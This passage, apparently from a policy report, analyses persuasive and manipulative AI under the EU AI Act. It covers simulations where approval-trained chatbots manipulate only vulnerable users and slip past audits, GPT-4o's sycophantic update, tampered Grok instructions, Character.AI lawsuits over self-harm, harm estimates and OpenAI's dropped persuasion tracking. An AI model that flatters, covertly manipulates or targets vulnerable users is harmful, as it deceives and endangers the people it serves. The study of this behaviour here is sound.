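| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 686 | 18 | 704 |

Training for approval favours the third chatbot. The company would see satisfaction rise by less than one percentage point and might welcome the result. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would find, on average, only one that was manipulative. An audit like De Freitas and colleagues', in which the simulated user shows no particular weakness, could miss the problem.

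Williams and Carroll also tried to reduce manipulation with further safety training and with a second AI model that filtered out problematic replies during training. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

Later events support part of this mechanism. The GPT-4o update showed that ratings from real users can push a widely used chatbot towards flattery, which fits the slight preference for sycophantic chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues found. But the updated model flattered people quite indiscriminately. No published study seems to have found a deployed chatbot that singles out its most vulnerable users, so that part of the mechanism remains a result from simulations. Outside researchers would find it hard to confirm, because they would need to compare how the same model treats many different real people.

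### Grok's claims about South Africa

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that this broke company policies. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks on changes to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

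Users noticed within hours because Grok's claims were so out of place. There is no evidence that the claims persuaded many people, and a later stealth trial by Velez and colleagues suggests that passing mentions have little effect. It is more worrying that one edit reached a huge number of conversations at once. The edit would not have changed Grok's tier under the AI Act, because Grok was still a general chatbot.

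### Character.AI

The most serious allegations concern Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, alleging that extensive and intimate conversations with its chatbots had led to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that other families later sued, claiming that the service had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence.

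Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss Garcia's case on that ground at that early stage. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including hers, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to her son's death.

In the same month, Kentucky sued Character.AI for allegedly preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called this the first lawsuit by a US state over harm from a chatbot.

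The company had meanwhile added pop-up messages that directed users to mental health resources, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, told Fortune (2025) that the ban was a good first step. But she questioned how the company would check ages and worried about how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect young people who had become dependent on them. She also objected that the company had kept the features that created this dependence, which adults can still use.

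Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits probably contributed, but *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company had also struggled to earn revenue. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the product was. It does show a limit of relying on lawsuits to control such products, because families who sue a bankrupt company may recover little even if they win.

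### Trials over addictive social media design

A jury has reached a verdict on harm to a particular user in one of the lawsuits against social media companies. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs in these lawsuits have focused on how the companies designed their services.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded $6 million in damages. Both companies asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, but the judge refused in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both had then appealed.

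One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case the state brought over children's safety. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw the two decisions as ending technology companies' freedom to "addict and harm children".

Since then, companies have settled at least two prominent cases before a verdict. In the second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers blamed the platforms for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled first. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled in early November, about a week after jury selection began, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

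The school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, brought the other case. It was one of more than 1,600 districts that filed complaints against social media companies, claiming that addictive platforms had harmed students, disrupted schools and forced districts to pay for help. Breathitt settled in May, shortly before its trial. Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, found that its agreement with Google entrenched the company's products in the district's schools and released Google from responsibility for possible future harms. These are odd terms for a district that regarded the products as dangerous, though a poor district may accept them because it needs the money. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether YouTube harmed the students.

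The first Los Angeles verdict is stronger evidence than any settlement. Jurors could examine one person's history in detail, which isn't possible with an experiment that reports only averages. Their finding doesn't conflict with the small effects in the feed experiments, which covered only adults.

However, an American civil jury generally has to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the appeals could still overturn this verdict. The jury considered the services' design, so its decision does not separate the recommendation algorithm from features such as notifications. The case also concerned one person, and people who sue are not a random sample of users. Even a correct verdict would not show whether the same design seriously harms one teenager in 50 or one in 50,000.

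### The missing comparison group

Counting more tragedies would not show how common such harm is, because some would occur among the users of any popular product. Suppose an app has 10 million users and, as in many countries, about 10 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. About 1,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if the app affected nobody. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, about 1,100 would die, and families and courts could not be certain which 100 deaths it had caused.

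Chat transcripts can help show whether a chatbot contributed to a particular suicide, since a chatbot that encouraged the person to die is a much more plausible cause than one that helped with homework. But they don't show what would have happened if the person had talked to nobody, or to a different chatbot. Transcripts from lawsuits are also unlikely to include people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because those people have no reason to sue.

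Companies could fill part of this gap with methods they already use. Before a full release, they often give an update to a random share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI could do this with its warning signs. If 10 million people kept the old model and 10 million received the new one, a share of 0.15% would mean about 15,000 users with signs of suicidal planning in each group. By chance alone, the difference between the groups would stay below about

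$$1.96 \times \sqrt{15{,}000 + 15{,}000} \approx 340 \text{ people}$$

in 95% of such comparisons. A rise of 3%, or 450 people, would therefore stand out. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, the expected number of such users is one or two.

In this comparison, a warmer chatbot might raise the count simply because people confide in it more, so researchers would also have to survey some users or, with their consent, check their health records. The comparison could cover only two versions of ChatGPT, because a company has no records of how people fare without a chatbot.

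## How an average effect translates into a level of risk

A regulator with perfect measurements of persuasion would still have to turn them into a level of risk. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but doesn't explain how to combine them. The simplest method is to multiply, which gives an expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times e \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of users and $p$ is the chance that a user sees the persuasive content. The effect, $e$, is the chance that seeing it changes the user's decision, and $h$ is the harm done by each changed decision. Companies know $N$, and experiments can measure $p$ and $e$, but hardly anyone has measured $h$.

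Political scientists already separate the middle two terms. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it when comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. In survey experiments, paying people to take part brings $p$ close to 1, so the results need a separate estimate of real-world exposure. An intention-to-treat effect already includes exposure, so multiplying it by $p$ would count exposure twice.

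### Ten million voters

In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved answers to a yes-or-no question by 1 percentage point. This is an intention-to-treat effect. If ten million people voted in a referendum on universal basic income (UBI), and all of them used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue about it, the same effect would therefore change 1% of the votes, or 100,000.

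The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 160,000 votes lost to 370,000 gained. From this result alone, someone could argue that the chatbot backfires or that it decides close referendums. But the interval rules out an effect as large as that of the single overt conversation, which moved answers by 21 points, or 2.1 million votes.

The trial's three-question index, a more precise measure, moved by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with an interval from 0 to 0.069. If opinions follow a bell curve and voters split about evenly, this shift would move 140,000 people from one side to the other, with an interval from 0 to 275,000. The conversion is rough, though. It predicts an effect of 14 points for the overt conversation, but the researchers measured 21.

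All these figures are probably too high for a company that wants a particular result. The assistant in the trial argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed some people towards UBI and others away from it. A company that wanted UBI to pass could win new votes only from people who did not already support it, and they made up about 40% of the stealth group. That cuts 100,000 votes to 40,000. If only three voters in ten use the chatbot, 12,000 remain. (The effect may have been larger among opponents of UBI, at 0.057 SD compared with 0.022 SD among supporters, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.)

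Each person who switches from "no" to "yes" changes the margin by two votes, so 12,000 switchers would change it by 24,000, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Few referendums are that close, but the chatbot could change the result of one that is. Velez and colleagues also warn that small effects could matter in a close election.

$h$ is very hard to estimate because the effect of the same 12,000 votes depends on the margin. They would decide the result if one side won by a tenth of a point, but not if it won by five points. It is also debatable whether a changed result is a harm. Supporters of UBI might welcome it, unless they consider covert interference harmful whichever side wins.

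### A year of shopping

The harm from shopping is easier to calculate because it can at least be measured in dollars. Suppose ten million people each buy ten e-books a year through an AI assistant told to sell sponsored titles. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to such a chatbot, compared with 22.4% on a search page. If the same 38.8-point difference held, the assistant would redirect 38.8 million of the 100 million purchases.

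The experiment did not measure what a redirected customer loses. The software picked sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and the loss is only the difference in value between the book a customer would have chosen and the one the chatbot promoted. If that difference is 50 cents on a book costing $7.40, the total loss is $19.4 million a year, or $1.94 per customer. The total would be $3.9 million if the difference were 10 cents and $38.8 million if it were a dollar.

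The participants' own choices suggest a fairly low figure. About two-thirds of them, even in the search group, preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. If a book is worth less than a dollar to someone, swapping it for another suitable book can hardly cost them more than that. People who spend their own $7.40 on a book presumably care more about which one they get.

Another approach is to count regretted purchases. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 in 100 people in the persuasion groups gave up a book they had first decided to keep, compared with about 1 in 100 in the search group. By this measure, the assistant would cause roughly 4 million regretted purchases a year, about a tenth of the purchases it would redirect.

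The size of $h$ can easily matter more than the number of people affected:

| Product | Purchases a year | Redirected purchases | Assumed loss on each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-books | 100 million | 38.8 million | $0.50 | $19.4 million |
| Loans | 1 million | 388,000 | $200 | $77.6 million |

Nobody has tested whether chatbots can steer borrowers as easily as readers. But even if the effect on borrowers were only a third as large, the loans would still do more damage than the books. A risk tier based on persuasiveness alone would treat the loan assistant and the book assistant identically.

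### The same average, two patterns of harm

Both calculations multiply an average effect by an average harm, which can hide who gets hurt. If a chatbot lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.03 SD on average, every user might feel very slightly worse, or 99% might feel the same as before while 1% suffer a catastrophic decline of 3 SD. The average is the same in both cases because 1% of 3 is 0.03.

If harm is proportional to the fall in wellbeing, the two cases are equally bad. Few people would accept that, because a person whose wellbeing collapses may stop working or attempt suicide, while someone whose wellbeing falls by 0.03 SD will probably never notice. If harm instead grows with the square of the fall, the concentrated case is 100 times worse.

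A trial can tell the two cases apart if researchers look beyond the average. These figures assume that wellbeing follows a bell curve before anyone uses the chatbot:

| | No effect | Everyone falls by 0.03 SD | 1% fall by 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | 0 | −0.03 SD | −0.03 SD |
| Spread of scores, in original SDs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| People per 10,000 more than 3 SD below the original average | 13 or 14 | 15 | 63 |

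A trial needs about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the average, which is more than almost any trial of everyday chatbot use has had. With only 10,000 per group, the increase from about 14 very low scores to 63 would be obvious. Researchers could publish the number of very low scores next to the average with almost no extra work.

In practice the count would miss some people. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20, someone who starts at 40 can fall by at most 2 SD. The worst affected may also stop answering surveys. So even a large trial that found a tiny average effect wouldn't be enough to dismiss the kind of harm that families have alleged in court.

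### Small risks to many people

Looking only for people at high risk is the opposite mistake, because it can miss many cases among people at low risk. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) illustrates this with data on Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 51% of the affected babies and mothers aged 40 and over had 13%, because mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies.

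A small shift in a whole population can also push many people past a dangerous threshold. If anyone more than 2 SD below average wellbeing needs treatment for depression, about 227,500 people in a population of ten million need it. If everybody's wellbeing then falls by 0.03 SD, another 16,700 people cross the threshold. Rose made a similar calculation for blood pressure, estimating that lowering everyone's by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

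His argument works because high blood pressure leads to heart attacks and strokes. A slightly more favorable view of a tax doesn't lead to anything comparable, except when a vote is nearly tied, so a tiny shift in political opinion isn't necessarily very harmful even if it occurs in a hundred million people. The argument therefore gives more reason to worry about small effects on mood, sleep or self-harm than on political opinion.

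Rose also warned that a cause can be hardest to find when everybody is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. The feed experiments have a similar problem, because everyone else writes posts to suit the ranking, and the experiments could not change those posts.

He also acknowledged that when a measure treats a whole population, each person gains so little that even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, a cholesterol drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. A rule against persuasion by chatbots could fail in the same way. If it made them more reluctant to tell 100 million people to see a doctor, the harm could easily exceed the benefit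 of preventing changes in opinion.

### Whether small effects accumulate

A single day's use may have a tiny effect, but people use feeds and chatbots for years. Some argue that small psychological effects matter because they accumulate. Sceptics reply that people forget, get used to repeated messages or hear opposing views.

The rate of forgetting makes an enormous difference. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 0.01 SD every week. If nothing fades, the effect reaches 0.52 SD after a year. If a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives each week, it levels off at

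$$\frac{0.01}{1 - r} \text{ SD}.$$

A test that Velez and colleagues ran before their main trial gives a rough value for $r$, the share of an effect that remains after each week. A one-sided chatbot moved opinion of social media by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. That is a loss of about 16% a week, so $r$ is about 0.84. At that rate, the yearly effect is about 0.06 SD, compared with 0.52 SD if nothing faded. Effects did not accumulate in their main trial, but it delivered too few arguments to be a good test of accumulation.

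The fading of a persuasive effect also matters less when people act before it fades. A customer who buys the wrong book on a chatbot's recommendation has spent the money even if he forgets the chatbot's praise by evening, so losses from purchases add up without any lasting change of mind. An opinion about a referendum only has to last until polling day, so a campaign has good reason to save its persuasion for the final week.

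Attachment may grow over time, since emotional conversations had an increasing effect on reliance during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. If dependence grows while changes in opinion fade, a companion app with a modest effect in its first month deserves more concern than a political chatbot with the same effect. But the trial was too short to show where the growth stops.

### Newspapers, advertising and rival persuaders

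Critics of the argument from scale reply that if small effects multiplied by large numbers of people put chatbots in a high tier, newspapers and advertising belong there too. The average campaign advert tested by Coppock and colleagues raised voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, although that could be due to chance. An advert with that effect, shown to ten million people, would gain 70,000 votes, about as many as the stealth chatbot. A popular newspaper that backs one party for decades might have a far larger effect.

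Chen and colleagues compared leading models with campaign videos and found that the chatbots persuaded more people per contact, which defenders can cite in reply. But adverts reach many people who would never have such a conversation with a chatbot, and a higher $e$ with a much lower $p$ can easily give a smaller total.

Societies regulate newspapers lightly because they value a free press, not because anyone has calculated that newspapers are harmless. Critics can also read a newspaper and reply to it, but they can't see a private chat with a chatbot. However, Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

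Scale alone does not justify stricter rules for chatbots than for newspapers. Anyone who wants such rules has to name another difference, such as secrecy, false claims or the lack of an editor who answers for the content.

Critics also argue that rival persuaders may cancel each other out. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots could argue for either side. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for a voter's less favoured candidate moved opinion by roughly 10 points. If two campaigns had equally good chatbots and reached equally many people, each might persuade 20,000 of the other's voters to switch, leaving the result unchanged.

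The effects of opposing persuasion plausibly cancel out when well-funded campaigns compete openly. They don't cancel out when a chatbot's owner does the persuading, because the other side cannot join the conversation. False claims don't cancel out either, because a voter who hears them from both campaigns is worse informed than one who hears none.

In shops and feeds, competition can leave the harm in place or add to it. If the assistants at two bookshops both promote sponsored titles, neither steers the customer back to the best book. Two apps that compete for a teenager's time in the evening may take up more of it than either would alone. The argument that competing influences cancel out therefore applies mainly to elections, the one area of persuasion that the AI Act lists as high-risk.

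### Manipulation without measurable harm

Some philosophers reject this calculation for manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They think the basic harm is to the process of deciding, not its outcome. Someone who is secretly steered into eating better is healthier, but has still lost some authorship of their own life. Financial losses are a further harm that follows from this loss of authorship.

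They do not conclude that manipulation is always wrong on balance, since it might save a life. They also don't quite argue that failed manipulation harms people, because they count an influence that the target sees through as only an attempt. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) supports the stronger view that even a failed attempt, such as a lie nobody believes, is wrong. It defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, and argues that all such action is blameworthy.

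The choice between these views changes what a regulator would count. Suppose the shopping assistant conceals its sales instructions. In the experiment, concealed persuasion raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 18.3 points over the search page:

- Someone who cares only about outcomes would count the customers who ended up with a worse book.
- Susser and colleagues would probably count all 18.3 million purchases that hidden influence redirected, even if the sponsored book was just as good.
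- Noggle's definition could cover every conversation in which the assistant tried to mislead, including those in which the customer ignored it.

Systems also rank differently under the argument from autonomy than under the argument from scale. A chatbot that argues openly and honestly for a tax may change many votes, but Susser and colleagues regard open, rational persuasion as almost always acceptable. An assistant that hides its political instructions wrongs its users even if it moves them by only 0.034 SD. This gives a principled answer to the objection about advertising. For Susser and colleagues, an advert with a psychiatrist's contact details on a health website is not manipulative, but it would be manipulative to show one to people with suspected depression at the time of day when their mood is lowest.

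Klenk and Hancock (2019) dispute this argument in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether a technology reduces autonomy rather than assume that it does. The experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, which measured how often dark patterns made people choose against their own stated preferences, comes close to such a test.

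The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a more basic objection from Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation usually leaves people free to choose and that much of it, as in courtship, is benign or even valuable. One reply is that people with false beliefs are less able to achieve their own goals, even if they are still free to choose. This reply is convincing when a chatbot invents statistics, but less so when it merely praises some books more warmly than others.

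Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation is also difficult to apply here because it requires intention, and a feed that learns from watch time has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible answers, including Michael Klenk's later proposal that it can be manipulative to influence people without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons. A company that trained a chatbot on approval ratings and never checked how it won them might be manipulative in this sense.

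A system based on harm can accommodate the argument in two ways. It could count lost autonomy as a harm, but then someone would have to decide how many manipulated book purchases are as bad as one ruinous loan. Or it could prohibit certain kinds of manipulation whatever their results, just as trespass can be unlawful even when it causes no damage. According to the encyclopedia, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right of this kind and thinks an approximate definition would be enough.

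The second route looks more workable. European consumer law already comes closer to it than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm. To enforce a rule without a harm condition, investigators would have to see a chatbot's hidden instructions, training goals and conversation logs, but they could find a violation without knowing how many people the chatbot had persuaded.

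## Classifying persuasive AI by intended use or by model capability

Under the AI Act, a system's tier depends mainly on its provider's intended use. AI companies classify their models by capability, and the EU does much the same with the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes this split between classifying systems by risk and models by capability. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chatbot, and neither fits the evidence on persuasion well.

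### Adding a use to the high-risk list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, without a new law. *Article 7*, an annotated copy of the provision from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives two conditions. The system must be intended for one of the eight areas already on the list, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of systems already listed. The July 2026 amendments did not change these conditions.

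Companionship and entertainment are not among the eight areas, so the Commission could not list companion chatbots, even with proof that they caused deaths, unless Parliament and the Council first changed the Act. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression might count as a medical device and become high-risk that way. The Commission would have a slightly stronger case for listing a video feed, because the areas include access to self-employment and democratic processes, but the feed's owner would reply that it is intended to entertain.

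To judge whether a risk is great enough, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. Here they are applied to two products, using the evidence from trials, audits and lawsuits:

| Criterion | Companion chatbot | Large video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Friendship, romance, role play | Entertainment and information |
| Extent of use | Wide, with some very long conversations | Very wide, often daily |
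| Data | Confidences, sometimes about health or sex | Viewing history, which can reveal interests and politics |
| Autonomy and human override | Nobody checks replies before users see them | Nobody checks the ranking before users see it |
| Harm so far, or significant concerns | Lawsuits over suicides, some settled | A jury verdict for one user, under appeal |
| Possible extent of harm | Severe for a few users | Small on average, possibly severe for some teenagers |
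| Dependence on the outcome | Users can leave, but some become attached | Users can leave, but some struggle to cut down |
| Vulnerability or imbalance of power | Children and isolated adults | Children |
| Reversibility | None for a death, unknown for attachment | None for lost time, probably high for opinions |
| Benefits | Company, though friendlier chatbots did not improve wellbeing in a month-long trial | Posts that users slightly prefer to the newest ones |
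| Protection under existing EU law | Consumer and data protection law, often without a platform risk assessment | Risk assessment under platform law |

The case for listing the companion chatbot is stronger than the case for listing the feed. The Commission can count "documented allegations" as evidence of significant concern, so it would not need to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. It also must not treat damage to health as easily reversible. Existing law weakens the case for listing the feed, because the largest platforms already have to assess their risks, whereas a small companion app may have no such duty.

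Article 7 doesn't weight its criteria or specify which listed system's risk a new system must match. The systems listed in Annex III range from software that assesses evidence in criminal cases to software that places targeted job adverts. If the allegations against Character.AI are even partly right, a companion chatbot probably poses at least as much risk as the job advert software. The main obstacle to listing companion chatbots is therefore the choice of areas in Annex III, which lawmakers made before most of this evidence existed.

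### Why a general chatbot can stay off the list

The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing, statements and technical documentation. A chatbot can persuade people during almost any use, so a list of high-risk uses covers only some of the cases. For example, the list includes software that judges whether someone should get a loan, but not a chatbot that talks the same person into a ruinous loan. That chatbot may still break consumer law or, if the harm is significant, the ban on manipulation.

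The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a company to avoid the high-risk list by saying its chatbot has no particular intended use. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promoted it.

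Business groups objected that this could pull general-purpose AI into the high-risk tier (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). Their worry is reasonable, since a general-purpose chatbot can also mark exams or screen job applicants. But a company could satisfy the rule by clearly and genuinely excluding the listed uses. Its chatbot could then refuse to help choose job candidates but still sell health supplements or urge lonely users not to log off.

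Under the Act, a political party that repurposes a general chatbot to win votes can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. Enforcing this rule depends on the authorities finding out. A party running a small open model on its own computers would be unlikely to be caught unless someone leaked the instructions it gave the model.

### Elections in the draft guidelines

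The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026 and closed its consultation on 23 July. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

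The draft contains the most detailed account so far of the election entry in Annex III:

| System | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy | High-risk |
| Software that targets and delivers political adverts | High-risk |
| AI-based app that matches voters with parties | High-risk |
| General feed that also recommends political posts | Not high-risk |
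| General chatbot that refuses to give voting advice | Not high-risk |
| Tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver | Not high-risk |
| Tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people | Listed, but can be exempt |

This would settle whether software that picks an advert for each voter falls under the entry. It also leaves general chatbots less clearly outside the entry than the text of the Act alone suggests. The draft's examples of safe behaviour are refusing to give voting advice and providing only neutral, factual information. Some Claude users asked for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures in November 2026. If a chatbot gave European voters a recommendation, its provider might need a better argument for keeping it off the list than a lack of intent to influence anyone.

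None of these classifications depends on effect size. The European Commission wrote that the actual result of a system is "immaterial" and that general feeds with an unintended influence on voters should stay outside the entry. A campaign chatbot is therefore high-risk even if it persuades nobody. X's feed algorithm is not high-risk, although switching it on moved several political opinions by around five percentage points in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. A practical reason for classifying by intended use is that a provider has to classify its system before launch, when it knows what it built the system for but nobody has measured the effect on real users.

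The treatment of campaign tools is harder to defend. Targeting software is in the high tier and slogan-writing software is in the low one, yet most experiments have found that tailoring a good message makes it only slightly more persuasive. A campaign could use an unlisted tool to write hundreds of messages, test them and send the best one to everyone. The Commission can reply that a human reviews and delivers what the tool writes, and so is accountable for it. That is a good reason to regulate the tool lightly, but it is unrelated to how persuasive the tool is.

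### Profiling as a stand-in for influence

The exemptions from the high-risk tier do not apply to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour. Under the Commission's draft, merely sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but making predictions about them is.

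Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, argues that this rule wrongly treats data processing as influence over behaviour. The EU wrote its definition of profiling for data protection law, where breadth makes sense because people should have rights over their data whatever a company does with it, but the definition is a poor measure of danger. A service that suggests songs and a bank that scores borrowers both profile people, but only the bank can deny someone a mortgage. Nannini also warns that the rule gives companies an incentive to replace transparent personalisation with opaque systems that avoid profiling.

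Experiments on persuasion support the central claim. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one chatbot had instructions to persuade and the other only placed sponsored books first, but both used the same models and let customers describe their tastes in the same way. Any sensible test of profiling would give the same result for both, so it would not detect the difference of 34.4 percentage points between them.

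The practical problem is smaller than Nannini suggests, though. The paper describes Article 6 as making every system in a listed area high-risk, but the Commission reads Annex III as an exhaustive list of particular uses. On that reading, profiling can keep a listed system in the high-risk tier but cannot put a music service there, because recommending music isn't on the list.

Nannini would have courts decide whether a recommender system poses a "significant risk" by considering four factors:

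- How much weight its recommendations carry in the final decision.
- How easily people can reverse the outcome.
- Whether they can understand and correct the system's picture of their preferences.
- Whether they keep real control, for example through alternatives that are not personalised.

A tool that suggests university courses might then be moved out of the high tier even if it profiles students, because they can consult the full catalogue and switch courses later. Software that rejects job applications before a person reads them would stay in the high tier.

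These factors describe influence much better than profiling does, but courts probably could not adopt them without a change in the law. Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission's draft also rules out any separate assessment of risk beyond the four exemptions in the text. The test would be more useful to lawmakers revising the Act.

It would also need some adjustment for chatbots. Nannini suggests that high transparency could make up for a moderate influence on decisions. Yet when Salvi and colleagues warned customers and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one. A court that gave the seller much credit for its label would overestimate the label's effect.

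### OpenAI's persuasion levels

Classification by capability assesses a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them. Persuasion was one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and OpenAI graded each from low to critical.

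OpenAI rated a model medium for persuasion if its content was about as convincing as typical human writing, such as a newspaper article. A high rating required the model to match a strong nationwide force for change, for example by running a political campaign. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

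In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as borderline medium. Its political messages were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. Later models have out-argued champion debaters and professional canvassers in written conversations, which would at least have raised the question of whether they had reached the high level. The answer would have depended on how one interprets "nationwide", because persuading someone in a conversation is a different skill from getting millions of people to start one. None of the experiments showed persuasion close to the critical level.

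### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Under the new version (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. It counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. On the evidence so far, they come out roughly like this:

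| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Arguably met, for example through false medical advice to millions |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly met, since tests measure changed opinions well but not the harm that follows |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the threshold | Doubtful |
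| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Probably met for long individual conversations with millions of people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly not met, since opinions fade and corrections work |

Ordinary commercial persuasion falls far short of the severity threshold. Even in the invented example of a chatbot steering a million loans, where each redirected borrower lost $200, losses totaled $77.6 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI's definition requires. Deaths could come closer to the threshold. About a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If a badly trained model led to the death of one in 500 of them, an illustrative rate, 2,000 people would die. These deaths would be spread over many months and hard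 to attribute, but they would be irremediable.

OpenAI's decision therefore applies its criteria fairly to political and commercial persuasion, but less convincingly to the manipulation of people in crisis. The company also gave reasons for handling the subject elsewhere. It forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views, studies its models' effects on emotional wellbeing and investigates misuse. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also cites restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for showing where content came from.

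### Objections to the removal

The most obvious objection is that rules for users do not replace tests before release. OpenAI promises to publish test results for the capabilities it tracks and to hold back models that reach the high level without adequate safeguards, but since April 2025 its framework has included neither promise for persuasion. A model's persuasiveness can change without anyone intending it, as it may have done between the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. A company that doesn't test for such a change may not notice it.

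It is less clear that the 2023 levels would have prevented much harm. About ten days after dropping them, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw. A test of how well a model argues for a policy would probably have missed this problem, because the updated model agreed with people rather than arguing them into anything. The episode is a good reason to test how chatbots treat vulnerable users, but a poor reason to restore the 2023 levels unchanged.

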